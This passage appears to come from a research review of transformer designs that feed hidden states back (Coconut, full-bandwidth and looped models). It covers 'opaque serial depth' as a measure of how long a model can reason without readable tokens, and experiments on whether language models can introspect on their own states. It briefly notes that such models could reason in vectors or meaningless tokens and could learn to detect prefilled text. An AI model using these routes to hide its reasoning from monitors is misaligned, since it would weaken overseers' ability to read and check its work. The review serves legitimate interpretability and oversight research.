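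$$\text{ordinary: } h_{t+1}^0=e(x_{t+1}),\quad x_{t+1}\sim p_t\qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } h_{t+1}^0=h_t^L$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. The model repeats this for a fixed number of steps, called continuous thoughts, and a second marker switches it back to writing words. Each thought has its own position, with keys and values, so later positions can attend to it as they would to a word.

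Coconut takes the hidden state used to compute the next-token probabilities and feeds it back into the first layer, so every layer can process it. A sampled token would pass on only one word and leave out how probable the others were. In Coconut, an earlier state can therefore affect a later one through the fed-back vector as well as through attention, with no token in between.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. At stage $k$, they replaced each of the first $k$ written steps with one or two continuous thoughts. They penalised only errors in the remaining text, so the thoughts had to help predict that text but did not have to encode the deleted steps. Because no sampling happens between thoughts, training can adjust each thought according to its effect on later ones. This training is slow because $n$ thoughts require $n+1$ forward passes in sequence.

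The table gives accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of invented categories.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
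| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA came from gradually removing the written reasoning steps during training. Models trained this way did almost as well when the continuous thoughts were replaced with meaningless pause tokens or left out entirely. In mathematics, continuous thoughts scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, but Coconut still did worse than written reasoning.

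Hao and colleagues also stopped the latent steps early and had the model continue in words. In one puzzle, the most likely next category after one latent step had a probability of 0.33. After two steps, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. They interpret this as a search that keeps several branches open at once, but it could also be ordinary uncertainty that the second step resolved.

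Hao and colleagues cite 2025 theoretical work by Zhu and colleagues, which shows that a continuous thought can hold several reasoning paths at once and solve certain tasks more efficiently than words can. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tests whether trained models rely on such vectors by perturbing Coconut's vectors and, for comparison, written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the causal structure of the steps in Coconut and in CODI, a method that trains a model's latent states to match those of a model that reasons in words. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) uses chess to test the common assumption that a model consults its latent thoughts like a scratchpad, and argues that the trained weights matter more. The ProsQA rows above are consistent with this.

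### Feeding back the word and the vector together

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, still samples a token at every step. It combines the token's embedding with the previous final state:

$$h_{t+1}^0=(h_t^L W_H)\odot\sigma\big(e(x_{t+1})\,W_G\big)$$

$W_H$ and $W_G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The word controls how much of each part of the vector passes through.

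Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, one scored 68.1% on GSM8K with feedback off and 70.7% with it on, using the same weights. On the harder MATH-500, it scored 45.4% and 49.0%. An ordinary model trained with roughly 1.7 times as much computation scored 70.1% on GSM8K and 47.4% on MATH-500, though it did better on both programming tests. Before instruction tuning, and without worked examples in the prompt, feedback often shortened the written reasoning. We would expect this if the vectors carried some intermediate results that the model would otherwise have written out.

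This design complicates the deletion test because one parallel pass over the text no longer rebuilds the cache. The model's inputs also included vectors that are not in the text. The text and weights still determine those vectors, but recovering them exactly requires repeating the generation one token at a time. Using three parallel passes on four generated solutions, Wang and colleagues recovered the keys to within about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions.

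Feeding back vectors also means that the same sentence can have different cached keys and values depending on whether the model wrote it or read it, which doesn't happen in an ordinary transformer. This is because software normally processes a prompt from plain embeddings, while the model's own tokens enter together with the fed-back vector. A model could in principle use this difference to learn to recognise a prefilled word. If the software also ran the prompt through a feedback pass, much of the difference would probably disappear.

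### The Feedback Transformer and looped layers

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) described the limit that these designs remove in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. They pointed out that an ordinary transformer can use only lower-layer states from the past, even though it has already computed the higher ones. Their Feedback Transformer blends the states of all layers at a position into one memory vector, using learned weights $\alpha_\ell$ that add up to one:

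$$m_t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,h_t^\ell$$

Every layer at later positions attends to these vectors, so the first layer can use the last layer's results from earlier positions. A later position can still attend to position 5 specifically, but it gets a blend of that position's layer states rather than each one separately. The model also has to process training text one position at a time.

To show why the limit matters, Fan and colleagues had models follow short programs of 100 statements that set, raise, lower and test the values of variables. Each new value may depend on the previous one. An ordinary transformer must compute each updated value at least one layer above the previous value, so after enough updates it has no layers left.

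| Model | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| LSTM | 82.8% | 32.1% |
| Feedback Transformer | 99.1% | 92.6% |

An LSTM, an older kind of network, updates a fixed-size state at every token, so it has no such depth limit. It handled three variables but not five, which Fan and colleagues attribute to having to store all the values in a single vector. The Feedback Transformer can also keep working on a result, and it has room to store many of them.

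*Recurrent depth* is another way to add unwritten steps. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 run once. If each run keeps its own cache, the depth rule still applies, and each run counts as additional layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, discuss a variant from 2025 in which the runs share a cache. The first run at a new position can then read what the last run cached at an earlier position, so information can return to the bottom of the stack at every token.

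### Sliding windows and states of fixed size

Other designs save memory by limiting how far back most layers can read the cache. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers use a sliding window and attend only to the last 512 positions. The other four are global layers, which can attend to the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens. If a question comes 2,000 tokens after the relevant state, the model can read that state directly in only four layers. Through the windowed layers, the information would need at least four steps to reach the question, with positions in between copying it forward. If the state was computed above the last global layer, no position outside the window could read it directly.

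Recurrent designs go further and merge the past into a state whose size doesn't grow with the text. In a simple version, called linear attention, the model adds each key and value to a matrix $S$ and reads it with a query:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t,\qquad o_t=q_tS_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

If all the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to $k_5$ returns exactly $v_5$. But at most 128 keys of 128 numbers can be mutually perpendicular, so in a longer text the query for position 5 also returns parts of other values. DeltaNet refines this design by first subtracting what $S$ already returns for the new key, so a new value can overwrite an old one with a similar key.

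Ordinary attention keeps a separate entry for position 5, whereas a fixed-size state keeps only what remains of it after later updates. Oomerjee and colleagues note that this forced compression may help a network apply rules systematically, while transformers are better at retrieval. Answering a question about one earlier prediction requires retrieval, but a recurrent model has to discard detail before it receives the question. Hybrid models keep ordinary attention in some layers, and their precise access to a distant position depends mostly on those layers.

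### How long a computation can run without a readable token

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything a person could interpret. Each operation takes at most two inputs, but many can run at the same time. Adding 1,024 numbers therefore has a depth of 10, because each round of pairwise additions halves how many remain.

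In an ordinary transformer that reasons in words, the longest such chain is one pass through the layers, however long the reasoning is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that this chain has at most 4,490 operations in Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 in Gemma 3 27B. The true numbers may be lower, because no practical method finds the equivalent calculation with the shortest chain.

Sheffield and colleagues use a similar measure with stricter rules for what counts as readable. Tokens qualify if the model first learned them by imitating human text or other human media, and if later training neither added meaningless tokens nor turned the old ones into a code for something else. Reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training still qualifies, because the measure has to be computable before training starts. They also allow more powerful basic operations, so their numbers are lower. For an ordinary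 transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. With the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B and 32,768 tokens, this gives $64\times(52+15+17)=5{,}376$. One pass through a 12-layer GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens gives only 804. But Coconut used six thoughts on GSM8k, which makes seven passes in a row and a depth of 5,628. Feeding back vectors thus lets a small model from 2019 compute for about as long without a readable token as one with 32 billion parameters.

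| Design | Longest run without a readable token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | one pass |
| DeltaNet or Mamba, another recurrent design | moderately longer than one pass |
| Layers looped $k$ times, separate caches | $k$ passes |
| Coconut with $n$ thoughts | $n+1$ passes |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | one pass for every generated token |

The last row applies to the full-bandwidth transformer even though it writes ordinary text, because its vectors form an unbroken chain alongside the words. A narrow channel can also be unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues describe a 2026 method called abstract chain of thought, in which a model reasons with newly added tokens that have no human meaning. Each token carries as few bits as a word, but the whole sequence counts as unreadable.

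For recurrent networks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound that grows in proportion to the length of the text, while Sheffield and colleagues rate Mamba and DeltaNet as only moderately deeper than ordinary transformers. These results seem to conflict because the networks use different kinds of update. A general recurrent network has to finish one update before it starts the next, but software can regroup the updates in Mamba and DeltaNet, much as it can add a thousand numbers in pairs.

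A model's opaque depth can depend more on whether its intermediate states are interpretable than on its architecture. DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by revising it over as many as 48 steps, and passes both vectors and tokens between them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if those intermediate states are interpretable, and roughly 48 times as great if they aren't.

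By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, loops its layers. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covered reports that it does, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats them as rumour. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would allow modest looping but not a Coconut-style chain of hundreds of steps.

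### Asking such a model about its own steps

A model that reasons in continuous thoughts can't reread them as words when it later explains its reasoning. It has to get their content from vectors or work the problem out again from the question. Few if any published studies test self-reports in models with fed-back vectors or looped layers. The original Coconut models are poor subjects for such tests because Hao and colleagues trained them on narrow sets of problems, not to converse about themselves. When Hao and colleagues applied the output matrix to the first thought in a math problem, they often found intermediate results of the calculation. This shows that an outside tool can put some of a thought's content into words, but not that the model can report it.

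A test could use two problems that differ in one number. The first might have three boxes of 12 eggs, giving an intermediate result of 36, and the second four boxes, giving 48. The experimenter would run both, copy the cache entries for the thoughts from the second run into the first, and ask the model how many eggs it had counted before the next step. Because the question would still mention three boxes, an answer of 48 would have to come from the copied thoughts, while 36 would suggest that the model had worked it out again.

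The instruction-tuned full-bandwidth models would allow a simpler experiment that doesn't need an artificial concept vector. After a model wrote a reply with feedback, the experimenter could keep its cache in one run and rebuild it from plain embeddings in another, then ask the same question about the reply in both. The text would be identical, so any difference in the answers would be a controlled direct effect. But rebuilding the cache would change every position of the reply at once, so the result wouldn't show which earlier state the answer depended on. The models may also be too small, at a billion parameters, since the clearest effects on self-reports so far come from much larger ones.

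## Which routes would count as direct access

Researchers can test for influence that bypasses the model's output by keeping the text fixed and changing an earlier state. This test relies on the assumption that a self-report depends on the model's output only when the influence passes through sampled tokens. That assumption needs checking because the model computes much of its cache from tokens it sampled, so a self-report that draws on the cache may also depend on the output.

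### Where the output enters the cache

If a model reads "The capital of France is" and samples the next word, that word takes position 6. As with reread reasoning, the keys and values there depend on the word and, above the first layer, also on earlier positions. The state at position 5 can therefore change them by changing which word is sampled, or by changing what attention brings in from position 5. A later report that attends to position 6 receives both influences in the same vectors, so we can't tell which route the influence took just from seeing that the report attended there.

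Suppose a user later asks the model whether it had been leaning towards "Lyon", and an experimenter measures how often it says yes under each combination of state and word. The numbers are invented:

| State at position 5 | "Yes" after "Paris" | "Yes" after "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| leans towards "Paris" | 5% | 60% |
| altered to lean towards "Lyon" | 20% | 60% |

When the model writes freely, it writes "Paris" from the first state and "Lyon" from the second, and changing from the first state to the second raises the chance of "yes" from 5% to 60%. With "Paris" fixed, the same change adds 15 points, so the report is not purely output-mediated. With "Lyon" fixed, it adds nothing. The 55-point rise can't be divided uniquely between the routes, because the split depends on which is changed first. If the state changes first, it accounts for 15 points and the word for 40, but if the word changes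 first, it accounts for all 55.

The claim that only the token route makes a report output-mediated is therefore correct if "the token route" means any influence that depends on a changed token. But what the model reads from its cache can still depend on its output.

The token route can also pass through what the user writes. If a model's state makes its reply gloomy and the user asks why it sounds sad, the model may report sadness because the user used that word. In that case, the state affected the report only through the model's output. An experimenter therefore has to hold constant all text between the state and the report, including user messages and the results of any tools the model called.

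Whether a report is output-mediated also depends on which state it describes. Suppose researchers steer a model towards the subject of bread, and after three sentences the model recognises from its own text that it keeps returning to it. If it later reports this recognition through the cache, the report is directly linked to the recognition. But if the steering produced the recognition only through those three sentences, the report is output-mediated with respect to the steering.

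### From a causal link to direct access

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a deliberately permissive standard. A self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects the two. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this as imitation of human reports. But they accept as introspective some of Gemini's reports about its *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a low setting, Gemini described its temperature as "relatively low" and gave the consistency of its responses as the reason.

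The temperature case uses the token route. The sampler applies the temperature setting after the network computes its predictions, so the same text produces the same cache at every temperature. The setting also affects how randomly the sampler draws the report's words, but this gives the network no information about the setting.

Cached predictions could still help the model interpret the tokens. At temperature $T$, the sampler changes the model's probabilities $p(v)$ to

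$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

If the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the second is sampled 1.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 18.8% of the time at 1.5. A model that saw the second word in its output and could recall the original 0.1 would have good evidence of a high temperature. It would recall the probability from the cache, but the temperature would still have influenced it through the sampled token.

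Lindsey's internality condition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* excludes this case because it requires that the influence not pass through sampled outputs. Philosophers often set stricter conditions. In the orthodox view that Comșa and Shanahan describe, introspection is immediate, with nothing outside the mind in between. *Missing the Subject*, a philosophical critique of their definition, draws on Sydney Shoemaker's account, in which being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, without the person having to infer it from evidence.

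A model can infer its earlier state without using any sampled tokens as evidence. In the prefill experiment, it could meet the internality condition by recomputing what it would have said from the sentence's cached activations. Combining caches from two runs would test whether the report depends on the earlier prediction itself, because this changes the prediction but keeps the text and the sentence's cached activations the same.

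*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than a third party could get it with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires a second-order process, meaning one whose input is a representation of another of the system's computations.

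| Condition | Token route alone | Cached route |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and causally linked to the state | possible | possible |
| Not routed through sampled outputs | impossible | possible |
| Not inferred | only if reading a written record doesn't count as inference | possible, but the model may also infer the state |
| More reliable than an outsider at equal cost | impossible if the outsider reads the same text equally well | possible, because the model has stored earlier results |
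| Second-order | possible | possible |

### What an outsider can recompute

Song and colleagues object to the permissive definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

In one experiment, two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The instruction was to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or simply a sentence. Across temperatures from 0 to 2, the models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, so they were apparently judging the sentence's style.

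In a second experiment, Song and colleagues compared each model's judgement of its own sentences with judgements by other models, which received the sentence and a description of the prompt. Neither did better than guessing, and the models had no advantage on their own sentences. *Missing the Subject* suggests a similar comparison. Song and colleagues' result is evidence against privileged access to temperature, but weaker evidence about other states, because the network receives no direct information about its temperature.

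Other comparisons have favoured the model. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a particular word in their coming reply, or to identify which of five similar questions had produced a given answer. Across four kinds of task, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). However, the other models had different weights, a problem that *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises about studies in which models explain their own activations better than other models can. A model is trained to work with its own representations, while another model first has to learn to interpret them.

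An outsider who has the weights and the full text can rebuild every cached state of an unaltered model, apart from rounding differences, so any privilege the model has can only come from needing less computation. Suppose a 64-layer model gets a 20-token question about an earlier state after a 1,000-token conversation. With its cache intact, the model runs $20\times64=1{,}280$ layer computations to reach its first prediction for the answer. The outsider has to run $1{,}020\times64=65{,}280$, about 51 times as many.

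This advantage depends on when we start counting computation, which the definition doesn't specify. The model has already done 64,000 layer computations on the conversation, and if we count those toward the report, its advantage disappears. Leaving them out seems more reasonable, because the model needed them to read and write the text anyway. But then an outsider who had saved a copy of the cache could answer with the same amount of computation as the model.

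That outsider could ask a copy of the model the same question and get the same answer probabilities. If asking a copy counts as a third-party process, no report can be privileged, so the definition makes sense only if we treat the copy's answer as the model's own report and compare it with other methods, such as a probe. A linear probe on a state of 5,120 numbers needs only 5,120 multiplications for one score, far fewer than a single layer needs. But someone first has to train the probe on labelled examples, and Song and colleagues consider only third parties "without special knowledge of the situation". Whether a report counts as privileged may therefore depend on whether a trained probe counts as special knowledge.

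The vector added in concept injection can't be recovered from the text and the weights alone. An outsider who also has the altered cache could rebuild the normal one and subtract it, and any difference larger than rounding error would reveal the injection. This method would be much more reliable than Claude Opus 4.1's reports of injected concepts, but it would take more computation because it requires another pass over the text.

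### Information in the text and in the states

Singh and colleagues express privileged access in terms of mutual information. Let $t$ be the text, $h(t)$ the hidden states the model computes from it, and $y(t)$ a label that depends on those states. They require $I(t;y)$ to be low and $I(h;y)$ to be high, so that the label is hard to predict from the text but easy from the states.

In Shannon's sense, an unaltered deterministic model with known weights can never meet this condition. The text determines the states and the states determine the label, which leaves no uncertainty about the label in either case:

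$$I(t;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid t)=H(y),\qquad I(h;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid h)=H(y)$$

With two equally common labels, both quantities are 1 bit.

The appendix to *Can LLMs Introspect?* partly concedes this. It argues that hidden states cannot contain more information about the text than the text itself does, and concludes that privileged access must concern how the text interacts with the weights. This argument works for an observer who doesn't know the weights. Suppose the text supplies one random bit, the weights supply another, and the label records whether they differ. The text alone gives 0 bits about the label, while a hidden state that stores the comparison gives 1. But once the observer learns the weights, the text also gives 1 bit, so an open-weight model would lose its privileged access as soon as someone downloaded it.

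Usable information avoids this problem because it depends on what the reader can compute. The condition is then that $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t\to y)$ is low and $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to y)$ is high. An unaltered model can meet this condition, because a reader that can't rerun the network may still be able to read its results from $h$.

This is also closer to what Singh and colleagues measured. They re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues based on *biofeedback*, a technique in which people learn to regulate bodily signals, such as heart rate, by watching them on a display. Ji-An and colleagues picked a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences by where the model's activations for them fell along it. They then showed the model labelled examples, asked it to label a new sentence, and interpreted success as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

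The sentences described moral or immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. When the direction came from a classifier trained to recognise moral violations, a model could find the right label just by judging the act. In another version, the direction was the main axis along which the activations varied. A linear classifier given only the average of the words' embeddings typically did as well as the model or better, so the label could still be predicted from the text.

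In a stricter test, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, so its direction no longer corresponded to morality. The accuracy of two Llama models then fell close to the score from always choosing the more common label. The researchers write that the text now contains almost no information about the label. This is again untrue in Shannon's sense, because the trained classifier's output is still a fixed function of the text, but shuffling does remove the easy ways of predicting the label without running the model. The failure is evidence that the models couldn't use the state in this task, but they also had to find an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from the examples in the prompt.

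A similar problem affects an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which the prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict which of three labels, derived from its activations, described how strongly it still favoured "Paris". Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from 450 examples and Gemma had only 30, but its result shows that the names alone help to predict the label.

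Concept injection meets even the Shannon version of the condition, because it changes the states without changing the text. Singh and colleagues accept that detecting injections demonstrates privileged access by definition, but they deny that this is enough for introspection.

### Reading a state and representing it

They argue that a model reads hidden states on every forward pass. When it classifies a review as positive, its answer depends on internal representations of sentiment, but nobody would call this introspection. The model can produce a label that describes its own activations by the same process. Even if an outsider cannot read those activations, that reflects the outsider's limited access and does not show that the model is introspecting.

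Singh and colleagues require "a computation whose input is a representation of another computation" of the same system. Taken literally, this excludes very little, since layer 30 always takes the results of layer 29 as its input. The more important requirement is that this second-order process be distinct from the model's ordinary processing. Psychology provides examples of such a separation. Two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and disturbing certain brain regions can impair confidence judgements without affecting performance. Comparable evidence in a model would be an intervention that disrupts its reports about a task but not its performance. Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't provide this evidence.

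Lindsey's fourth condition has a similar purpose. He imagines asking a model about its thoughts while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about" because the question invites those words, then say "love" because of the stimulation. It would not have recognised what it was thinking about at any point before the last word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. He treats a "yes" as indirect evidence of recognition, but acknowledges that the model may have registered only that the thought was unusual.

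The main disagreement is over whether that is enough. Singh and colleagues require at minimum that the model can tell an injection from an odd prompt, which the models they tested couldn't do reliably. But they add in a footnote that some prompts would very probably produce states similar to those an injection produces. Their test would be fairer if they first showed that the two sets of states differ in a way the model could detect.

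A separation between a model's reports and its behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of direct access either. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such a separation, but a model can name the language of a passage without representing its own processing.

The second-order requirement doesn't favour either route. A model can reread "Wait, that's wrong" in its reasoning and conclude that it had been unsure, which is a token-based judgement about its own earlier computation. A model can also name an injected concept through its cache while representing only the concept, not its own computation. Even when the cache holds suitable states, the model may not use them, as apparently happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had done an addition.

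### Whose state the report describes

A model could read a state accurately without identifying the state as its own. Shoemaker observed that when you feel hungry, you can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. You may be wrong about what you feel, but you can't mistake another person's feeling for your own. *Missing the Subject* argues that introspection needs this immunity, and that the immunity depends on a kind of information that can only be about oneself.

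Written output is not information of that kind. Someone who reads a confused paragraph about elephants may conclude that its author was anxious, and would reason the same way whether or not they wrote it themselves. Similarly, a model that judges its temperature from its own text could judge another model's temperature in the same way.

This is a convincing objection to reports that use only the token route. But *Missing the Subject* also claims that the textual record is the only continuity in current systems, and gives this as one reason to deny that they have a persisting subject. The injection experiments contradict the claim about continuity, because the models' reports changed while the text stayed the same. In an ordinary conversation, the text is enough to rebuild the cached states, but the model still reads those states when it answers.

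The cached route may not provide immunity. Attention normally reads only the current conversation's cache, so the states it reads come from the model's own processing. But software can insert entries from another run. Researchers did this with Llama by replacing a cached request, which changed the model's verdict about a prefill. The model may then attribute to itself a state that arose in a different conversation.

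Philosophers have disputed similar cases in people. Gareth Evans imagined a person whose brain receives signals from someone else's body. In his view, this person doesn't have genuine bodily awareness, and a memory that came from another person's past would be a *quasi-memory*, so genuine awareness and memory are still immune to errors about whose body or past is involved. By the same reasoning, a report from a swapped cache is a quasi-memory, while one from an untouched cache could still be immune. Shoemaker concluded instead that if such an error is possible, the judgement must have relied on identifying the subject all along.

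A more common difficulty arises without any tampering. The cache also contains states that the model computed while processing the user's messages, and a representation of anger at one of those positions may describe the user. A model asked about its own mood would therefore have to distinguish the user's anger from its own, even within a single cache. Computing a state doesn't determine whose anger the state represents.

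### Written reflection after the question

Under most of these standards, it is doubtful that written reasoning counts as direct access. Naphade and colleagues forbid it in their tests because a model asked for the third word of its next reply could write out the reply and count the words. An outsider could get the same result by prompting the model, so the ban makes sense for that task.

The ban on writing is too strict as a general rule, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers per token. Suppose someone asks a model whether it had considered another answer. Even when the relevant states are in the cache, the model may not have enough layers to find the right position, retrieve the alternatives and compare them with what it wrote. If it isn't allowed to write out intermediate steps, its failure could be mistaken for a lack of access. People can take several seconds to reflect,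 and Comșa and Shanahan mention a "self-referential inner monologue" as one form that introspection might take.

Internality can include such reflection if we separate the tokens written before the question from those written after it. Suppose the model first writes "that word seemed unlikely at the time" and then concludes that the word was an accident. The conclusion may depend on the earlier state only through that sentence, in which case a strict reading of Lindsey's condition would reject it. But the sentence itself may have drawn on the cached prediction. An experimenter could hold all the text up to the question fixed and treat everything after it as the report. If the reflection still changed with the earlier state, that state would have a controlled direct effect on the report as a whole.

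The experimenter would still have to check the first affected words and, as in Lindsey's scoring, reject any report the model could have inferred from them.

Forbidding written steps doesn't guarantee self-access either. Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without writing any reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to those later choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But in another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention over more of the dilemma in layer 60. Copying this attention pattern into a run that asked for an immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the immediate answer and the prediction. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the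 dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model may predict its later choice by analysing the dilemma more carefully, without representing anything about itself.
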